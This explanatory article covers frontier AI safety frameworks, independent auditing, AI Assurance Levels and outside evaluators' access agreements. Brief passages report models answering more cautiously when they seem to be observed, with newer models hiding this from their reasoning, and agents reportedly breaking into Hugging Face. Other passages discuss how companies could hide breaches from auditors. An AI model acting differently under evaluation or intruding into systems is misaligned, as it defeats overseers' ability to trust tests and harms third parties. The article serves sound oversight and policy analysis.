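# Independent Oversight and Periodic Revision of AI Safety Commitments

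## What AI safety commitments are, and how they lose trust and go out of date

AI safety commitments are companies' public statements about what they will or will not do to limit the risks of the AI systems they build. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable at the time. A frontier developer usually gathers its commitments into one document, called a safety framework. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

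Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer is keeping the commitments in these documents, and AI can advance so far within months that keeping them no longer does much good. Independent oversight addresses the first problem by having people from outside the company examine what it does. Periodic revision addresses the second by having the developer reconsider its commitments on fixed dates or after certain events.

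### One commitment, from threshold to safeguard

Frameworks differ in length and vocabulary, but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how they change between versions, describes the same structure in all of them. The developer names capability thresholds (levels of model ability that call for some action), promises tests to establish whether a model has crossed one, and states what happens if it has. The main companies track biological risk, cyber risk and the automation of AI research, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Anthropic's commitment on chemical and biological weapons is a good example because it has the longest public record.

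The threshold comes first. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. The wording includes no number, and applying it depends heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted.

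Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. It also asked experts to probe the model for dangerous assistance, set it long virology tasks, and checked whether it could help someone evade DNA suppliers' screening of orders. These tests are all proxies, because testing the threshold directly would mean building the weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the document that accompanied the release, reported that the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help the threshold describes.

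As a result, Anthropic applied a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, without having concluded that the model had passed a threshold. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed deployment if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company described its decision as erring on the side of caution and kept the option of relaxing the safeguards if later test results were lower.

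Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards meant to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. They include classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, and rewards for people who report ways around them. In July 2026, Anthropic still kept the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 5 because it treated the model as able to help with known weapons but not with novel ones.

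Outsiders have to take a lot on trust. The published record shows which tests Anthropic ran, but it is much weaker evidence of how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, or of whether the classifiers cover all the traffic they should.

### From one framework to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September, and OpenAI followed with a "Beta" version of its Preparedness Framework.

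An agreement at the AI Seoul Summit then spread the practice. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and Zhipu, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments are voluntary, and the policy database AGORA reproduces them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how it chose them, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The signatories promised less on outside scrutiny. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others help check that they follow their frameworks, so a company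 could meet this commitment by explaining that no outsiders are involved.

More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's page on the commitments. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a published framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In September 2026, Zhu counted twelve developers that had published one. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, but described the frameworks' effectiveness in practice as uncertain.

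### Credibility and currency

A commitment lacks credibility when outsiders cannot detect a breach, or when a breach has few consequences for the developer. Vague wording is enough to make a breach undetectable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found many commitments too loose for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. A developer that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The scores depend on the graders' own criteria, so the 54% probably matters less than the gap, which suggests that most developers could do far better by copying each other. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, still found "weak teeth" in the updated frameworks, which sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent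 audits or a clear statement of who decides.

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government's testers examine their systems before release. By late April 2024 three of them had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). This account is second-hand, and the three may have delayed access rather than refused it. The responsible ministry said the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

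Sometimes developers disclose their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It also said that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and it deserves credit for publishing these lapses, but outsiders could not tell whether it had disclosed them all.

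A commitment goes out of date when models become too capable for its tests or safeguards, even if the developer follows it to the letter. Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026 with its threshold for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Once models pass most of the tests, the results no longer distinguish a model just under the threshold from one well over it.

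Anthropic's current policy leaves the tests open, which helps keep it up to date. The company writes that it cannot specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained. It acknowledges that people may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. This makes the commitment harder for outsiders to check.

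### Why a sincere promise becomes costly to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when someone makes it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model reaches some threshold before the safeguards are ready. The threshold is far off, so the developer doesn't have to give anything up yet, and the promise immediately improves its reputation with customers, employees and legislators. Two years later the model exists, the safeguards are late and a rival is about to release. The developer already has the benefits of the promise, and keeping it would now only set the company back. This can happen even if the developer made the promise honestly. Outsiders who foresee it will discount the promise from the start, which also hurts a developer that would have kept its word.

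Anthropic has done something close to this, though the change is open to interpretation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separates Anthropic's own plans from industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* identifies the same coordination problem, in which a company's safeguards achieve less when its competitors lack comparable ones.

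Anthropic argues that pausing alone would do less good than it once assumed, which would be a valid reason to change its mind, beyond the temptation to do so. But a company giving in to competitive pressure would have a strong incentive to make the same argument. Anthropic notes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it loosened the promise before anyone could see whether the company would have kept it.

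Anthropic kept a conditional version of its old promise. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This promise is easier to believe than the old one because it lapses when keeping it would let a rival catch up, but for the same reason it offers no protection in a close race.

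### The deterrence condition

A simple inequality shows what it takes to hold a developer to a promise that has become expensive. Let *b* be the developer's gain from a breach, *p* the chance that someone examines the matter, *q* the chance that an examiner finds the breach and reports it, and *F* the cost to the developer once the report is out (lost contracts, fines, departing staff). The expected cost of a breach is then *p* times *q* times *F*, and a developer that weighs only gains and costs keeps its promise if

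$$b < p \cdot q \cdot F$$

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has promised eight weeks of testing before each release. Skipping the tests would earn it $10 million, and exposure would cost it $60 million. If the chance of an examination, *p*, is 0.2 and the chance that an examiner finds and reports the breach, *q*, is 0.5, the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.5 × 60, or $6 million, so breaking the promise is profitable. If a reviewer works inside the company for several months and *p* rises to 0.9, the expected cost becomes $27 million, and keeping the promise is more profitable. But if the developer may also strike findings from the reviewer's published report, and *q* drops to 0.1, the expected cost falls to $5.4 million and breaking the promise is profitable again. If exposure costs only $8 million, no amount of inspection is enough, because even certain discovery would cost less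 than the $10 million gain.

Vague commitments lower *q*, because an examiner who cannot say what would count as a breach will miss real ones. The examiner may also report breaches that never happened. Let *q*₀ be the chance that an examiner wrongly reports a compliant developer. A compliant developer now also faces an expected loss of *p* times *q*₀ times *F*, so the condition tightens to *b* < *p*(*q* − *q*₀)*F*. As the wording gets looser, *q* and *q*₀ approach each other, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and the developer gains nothing by complying.

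The inequality wrongly treats a company as one calculating person. Anthropic's tests ran three days late through oversight rather than calculation, and the threat of punishment does little to prevent oversights, although an outside examiner might well catch them. The inequality also doesn't address whether commitments are out of date, because a developer that faithfully runs an obsolete test has not breached its commitment.

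### Kinds of check

Checks are usually classified by who performs them. In a first-party check, the developer examines itself, as Anthropic does in its risk reports, where it assesses the dangers of its own models and how well its safeguards work. A second-party check comes from someone with an interest in dealing with the developer, such as a bank that examines an AI supplier before signing a contract. A third-party check comes from a body independent of both. The line between second and third parties is less clear when the developer selects and pays the examiner, so some writers on algorithmic auditing class a hired contractor as a second party.

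Checks also differ in what they examine and what they produce. People often cause confusion by calling a test of a model an audit of the company.

- A **model evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The virology tasks that Anthropic set Claude Opus 4 are an example.
- An **audit** establishes whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, require that a frontier AI audit be the work of a third party with deep access to non-public information, and they grade such audits by how much confidence each can give. For the weapons commitment, an auditor might check whether the classifiers really run on all the traffic they should cover, and who approved the exemptions.
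- An **inspection**, in the sense used here, is an examination by a public authority, normally one with legal power to enter premises or demand records.
- A **certification** is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard, usually for a limited period and usually on the strength of an audit.

An evaluation cannot replace an audit. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of models, hardware and how a company governs itself, and that a model can do harm inside the company without ever reaching a customer. Even a flawless test of the model would not show an outsider whether staff can switch off its safeguards. An audit's conclusions, though accurate when made, may become misleading within days or weeks once the developer changes the system.

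### When the author of a promise can rewrite it

The deterrence condition assumes that the promise doesn't change, but most developers can revise theirs, so a company under pressure can do that instead of breaking it. If revision costs the company an amount *r* in criticism and internal argument, the promise holds only if *b* is smaller than both *p·q·F* and *r*. In the example above, the embedded reviewer raised the expected cost of a breach to $27 million. If rewriting the eight-week rule costs only $3 million, the developer will rewrite it, and the reviewer will find no breach. Even with better auditing, a commitment therefore constrains a developer very little if the developer can freely revise it.

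Making revision impossible would be worse in another way, because it would keep outdated measures in place. The early Responsible Scaling Policy specified placeholder tasks for testing how well models act on their own. Anthropic replaced them with what it considered a stronger test, although on one reading the policy required it to amend the text first. A policy that could not be changed would have kept the placeholders. In AGORA's text of the Seoul commitments, signatories may change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they publish their reasons. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice for legislators in its discussion of California's frontier AI law. Rules written too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting leaves the public exposed.

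Outsiders can't always tell whether a company changed a safety commitment for good reason or for convenience. After missing its three-month testing deadline by three days, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be right, but a company that just found the deadline inconvenient would make the same change.

A sharper dispute concerns ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 with no public definition of ASL-4 in its policy, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, called this a broken promise. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. The disagreement was over whether to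 judge Anthropic by its original promise or by the version in force when it released the model.

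## How an outside audit of an AI developer works

In a dispute like the one over ASL-4, an auditor must first settle which version of the policy applies, or the finding will only restart the argument. An audit of a frontier developer then follows much the same order as a financial audit. The auditor agrees on the scope, sets the criteria, collects evidence, tests its reliability, reaches a judgement and writes a report, then returns later to check whether the conclusions still hold.

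Suppose a company writes in its safety framework, "We monitor internal use of our models." Nearly any company could say this truthfully, since having an engineer glance at one log a month would count as monitoring. But internal use can be risky because companies run unreleased models in-house, sometimes with broader permissions than the public product has. An outsider who tests only the public product sees none of this use.

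### Turning a vague promise into a finding

The scope defines which models, users and months the audit covers and excludes. For the monitoring promise, the difficult cases are unreleased research models, automated agents that run without a person watching, and staff permitted to bypass the logging. An audit of only the employees' chat tool could be correct about that tool and still miss most of the risk.

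The criteria define what counts as keeping the promise. With the company's agreement, an auditor might restate the promise to say that between January and June, the company logged every session in which an employee or automated agent used a listed model, software screened each log within 24 hours, and someone outside the user's team closed every alert within three working days. These details are invented, and a real company would dispute some of them. If a framework gives no numbers, the auditor has to find them in internal procedures, law or industry practice. If the company supplies all the details, it can choose standards it already meets.

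Each part of the rewritten claim needs its own evidence and its own test.

| Part of the claim | Records | People to interview | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of models is complete | Model inventory; computing power used by each project | Infrastructure managers, research leads | Compare total computing power with the listed models and ask about any gap |
| The company logged every session | Session logs, access permissions, register of exemptions | Engineers who run the logging, ordinary users | Run sessions at known times and look for them in the logs |
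| Software screened each log within 24 hours | Timestamped results, history of settings | Staff who maintain the software | Plant forbidden requests and see whether they raise alerts |
| An outsider to the team closed each alert in three days | Alert queue, reviewers' notes, organisation chart | Reviewers and the people they reviewed | Pick closed alerts at random and redo the review |

Auditors need interviews as well as documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He exaggerates, but the monitoring example supports him. The alert queue might show that a reviewer closed 400 alerts in one afternoon, and the reviewer can explain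 that a manager wanted the queue empty before a launch.

Auditors test the evidence by checking it against something the company did not prepare for the audit. An auditor who reads only the logs won't find a session that the logging missed, so some tests have to start from computing records or from sessions the auditor ran.

Auditors need judgement when the results are untidy, as they usually are. If twelve sessions are missing from the logs, all from one agent, the auditor has to decide whether a software fault explains the gap and whether the same fault could affect other agents. Financial auditors distinguish error from fraud at this point. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already provide.

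They also want the report to state its scope, how much confidence readers can place in its findings, the auditor's conclusions and reservations, the reasoning behind them, and what the company should fix. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections are recorded. Directors and senior executives receive the full text. The public may receive only a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. How much the company can remove depends on its contract with the auditor.

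Auditors follow up to check repairs, and also because findings can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. If the company replaced its screening software, the finding about screening would lapse, while the finding about the model inventory could stand. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings that can change at any hour. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should void a finding.

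### Why the audit covers the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the source of these proposals, appeared in January 2026 with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage founded the nonprofit after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on policy. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as an unusually action-oriented think tank. It plans some pilot audits, but auditing is not meant to be its main work.

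Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that would probably gain from a market in audits. These organisations include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard for AI and also helps fund AVERI. These ties are a reason for some caution about the paper's case for auditing, but less of a reason to doubt its admissions about what auditors cannot yet do.

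The paper's definition of an audit covers both verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its practices against relevant standards. A developer can pass one and fail the other. For example, if the relevant standard called for daily review of alerts, a developer that truthfully says it reviews them once a year would pass the verification but fail the evaluation.

The risks in scope are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and report that it covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. They exclude broad effects on society, such as economic upheaval and the gradual loss of human skills,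 because they include only harms that can be linked directly to what one company did or failed to do.

Their main argument for examining the organisation is that an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the company as a whole, which they call an abstraction error. An auditor might test the flagship product while a riskier research model runs in-house. Or the company might add a tool or relax a filter after the test, changing how the same model behaves. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm inside an agent that chains many steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model low-risk. Finally, a company can defend its public service well but store its model weights badly, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

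Auditors would look at governance and computing hardware as well as models. They would examine hardware because computing power that a company cannot account for may point to an undisclosed training run or just to poor records, and an auditor would want to know about either.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a smaller role for outside assessments in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The report presents them as support for the two stages of a developer's own risk assessment, which cover what a model can do and how well the mitigations work.

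An audit that covers the whole company is much harder to staff. Chiodo argues that the audit team must match the development team role for role, because a team cannot audit a role it lacks the expertise to understand. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The value of an audit depends heavily on what the auditor was able to see. Brundage and colleagues propose grading this with AI Assurance Levels, which run from AAL-1 to AAL-4. A high level does not mean that the company is safe, because an auditor could conclude at that level that the company's safeguards are very poor.

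| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment soon |
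| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment soon |

The costs are loose guesses, and Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to them.

At AAL-1 the auditor has black-box access, which means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. The auditor can try several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off the classifiers. The auditor also receives a few internal documents and interviews key staff. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or an obvious mismatch between a policy and the company's documents. The auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so deliberate concealment would succeed. To check the monitoring promise, an AAL-1 auditor could read the monitoring policy and question the person in charge, but would have little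 way to tell whether the logs were complete. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report on sabotage by AI models among the first audits at this level, and admit that such work would not be called an audit in some other fields.

AAL-2 adds partial access to the model's internals (grey-box access), samples of training logs, records of computing power and management decisions, and interviews across several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations and checks that the model being tested is the one the company deployed. These methods can expose negligence or a habit of publishing only favourable results, but they depend on the samples being representative and the company not actively deceiving the auditor. Most of the tests in the monitoring example would need at least this level.

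From AAL-3 upwards, the auditor no longer assumes that the company is acting in good faith. The auditor has white-box access, meaning full access to the internals of every model, may examine any system or decision, and continuously monitors relevant internal communications. Someone other than the company pays for the audit. A full account of the company's computing power lets the auditor rule out large undisclosed training runs. One fairly simple way to provide continuous monitoring is to place evaluators inside the company, much as American regulators already place people inside large banks and nuclear plants. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, but it could still fail if the company tampered with the monitoring equipment. Brundage and colleagues therefore would not expect a very suspicious reader to rely on it when the stakes are very high.

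At AAL-4, auditors assume that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, hardware would produce cryptographic evidence of what it had run, and engineers would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Staff could earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power. The approach is modeled on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. An entirely new method of evasion could still go undetected.

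They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest defining that group, for example, as companies that in the past year built a system within three months of the best then available. They make no recommendation about who should face AAL-3, which they call at least very difficult today, or AAL-4, which they call infeasible. The main obstacle is showing that auditors have seen everything. An employee can carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and proving that nobody did so is far harder than examining the weights that remain. Secrecy is another obstacle. In a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, engineers tested software that lets an outsider evaluate a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small systems outside production.

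The levels are useful mainly because an auditor who uses them must state what they took on trust. They are less convincing as a scale, because each level combines time, access, methods and independence, and a real audit may score high on one and low on another. For example, two weeks of white-box access would not clearly fit any level. Brundage and colleagues call their descriptions preliminary sketches that need more rigorous definition.

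Current practice can fall short of even the lowest level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release and received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work, even though evaluating a model is a narrower task than an audit.

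### How many records an auditor has to read

No auditor can read every log, so most audits rely on samples. Let *r* be the share of records that show a breach and *n* the number the auditor picks at random. Each record has a chance of 1 − *r* of being clean, and all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If one record in a thousand shows a breach, *r* is 0.001, and a sample of 500 has about a 39% chance of containing at least one breach. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor needs about 3,000 records. The sample size needed for 95% is roughly 3 divided by *r*, so 300 records are enough when one in a hundred shows a breach.

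The total number of records hardly affects what a sample can show, as long as it is much larger than the sample. This makes auditing large companies practical, but it also limits what a clean result means. Finding no breaches in 3,000 records is evidence that fewer than about one record in a thousand shows a breach. A company with 100 million sessions could still have nearly 100,000 breaches. If it had only ten, the same sample would have about a 0.03% chance of including any of them. Sampling is therefore a good way to find routine carelessness but a very poor way to find a rare breach, such as a single session in which somebody copied the weights.

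The auditor also has to recognise a breach when reading it. If auditors notice only half the breaches they read, the chance of detection with 3,000 records falls from 95% to about 78%. If all the breaches happened on one day of the year, an auditor who saves effort by reading everything from ten random days has a chance of under 3% of picking that day.

The calculation fails if the company deliberately hides breaches, because *r* is the breach rate in the records the auditor can draw from, and the company controls those records. If it hides nine in ten breaches, *r* falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and a sample of 3,000 records has only a 26% chance of revealing one. If it hides them all, *r* and *P* are both zero, however many records the auditor reads. A company that learns in advance which records the auditor will pick can get the same result by correcting only those.

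The auditor needs evidence that the company cannot easily edit, not just more documents to read. Examples include logs that reveal tampering, computing records from a separate system, and testimony from employees with legal protection. Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 cost so much largely because they require this kind of evidence.

### Missing standards and immature tests

Critics of mandatory audits object that auditors have no settled standards to apply. Illinois has passed a law requiring auditors of large frontier developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that such a mandate has no defined methodology, no standards for what an audit should assess and no system for certifying auditors. While the Illinois bill was in committee, the state's Senate Republican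 leader complained that nothing in it seemed to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Legislators then amended the bill to clarify who may audit and what an audit should include.

The wider objection is largely correct. Brundage and colleagues themselves write that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. The standards that do exist mostly tell auditors how to behave, and say much less about what a frontier developer ought to be doing:

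- ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. It covers the certifiers rather than the AI systems, as City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* explains.
- ISAE 3000 is a general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results. It defines the parties to an engagement and their roles. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that this framework already suits AI and lacks only the right content. For a frontier audit, that content is the difficult part.
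- AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations, with questions about access and conflicts of interest.
- Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) gives auditors procedures for checking controls, but at companies that use AI services.

Governments are moving cautiously. NIST, the American standards agency, has outlined a draft standard on testing AI that avoids prescribing particular methods because they are changing too fast. In July, nine countries and the European Union issued joint guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. European standards for general-purpose AI will not arrive before August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

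Even with better standards, the tests themselves would still be weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions from results beyond the specific settings of the test. The problem grows as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents, because each added agent brings new sources of variation. Even with one model, the same input can produce different outputs by chance, so a single pass proves little, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out.

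A model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, and an AI model could develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave frontier models identical tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling ordinary use does not let evaluators anticipate new problems.

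Evaluations still have some value despite these problems. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. But the problems are a reason for an auditor to be slow to certify that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Defenders of audits reply that much of an auditor's work doesn't depend on the tests being good. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the Illinois requirement relatively modest because the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own published framework, and doesn't have to judge the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. An auditor can establish that a company ran the evaluation it promised, on the model it released, before the date it gave, even if specialists disagree about what the evaluation measures. An auditor can likewise check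 the monitoring promise by establishing whether the session logs are complete.

This reply justifies starting before the science matures, and it is convincing for verification, the first half of Brundage and colleagues' definition. It is much less convincing for the second half. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its procedure for deciding that a model was below a capability threshold but have no reliable way to tell whether the decision was right. Checking a company against its own framework also rewards vague drafting, and the NYU center accepts that the Illinois audits will serve their purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks. If a framework says only "we monitor internal use of our models", an auditor working from that text alone would have to pass the company whose engineer reads one log a month.

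## What outside evaluators may see and publish

An auditor needs permission to see a company's records, question its staff and publish the findings. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated these permissions with several outside organisations. The terms differ a great deal, even between METR's agreements with the two companies.

### The September pledges and METR's terms

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down, and he proposed bringing outside evaluators into the laboratories. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic's lead, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The public was still alarmed that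 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July.

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the phrase is vague because access varies among employees. Some employees of a large company can read most of its code and internal chat, while others see only their own project.

OpenAI gave more detail ten days later, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the document is built around the safety case, a structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity such as training a model or using it in-house. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether the team followed the conditions it set for itself. The company would get time to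 fix problems before the assessors published them, and could request redactions.

On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. This standard is more useful than "employee-like" access because it specifies which employee's access should be matched. METR was about to start work inside Anthropic, so its proposal was partly a negotiating position, but it is still the clearest standard for judging the agreements that followed.

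### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In a follow-up story carried by NDTV, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but evaluators may challenge these publicly. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, with much the same publication rights as the second tier. The step from the first tier to the second probably matters most for the public,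 because at that point the company can no longer block publication entirely.

SecureBio, a first-tier evaluator, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report despite the approval rule, but readers of a first-tier review can't tell what the evaluator would have written without that rule.

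METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops and office space.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes). The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best documented.

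| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems open to the evaluator | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, code, data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents |
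| Contact with staff | Anthropic urges staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees chosen by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names | An OpenAI point of contact; Mother Jones reports that OpenAI pre-approves the researchers Transluce may consult |
| Length | Under way since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Who sets the questions | METR makes its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Apollo tests four agreed claims | Transluce reviews an agreed set of evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
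| Redaction rights | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with restrictions on what employees said | Transluce has editorial control, but may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | METR may question a redaction in public without revealing the content | Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions | Transluce may appeal to executives and a board committee, and may say if restrictions affected its conclusions |

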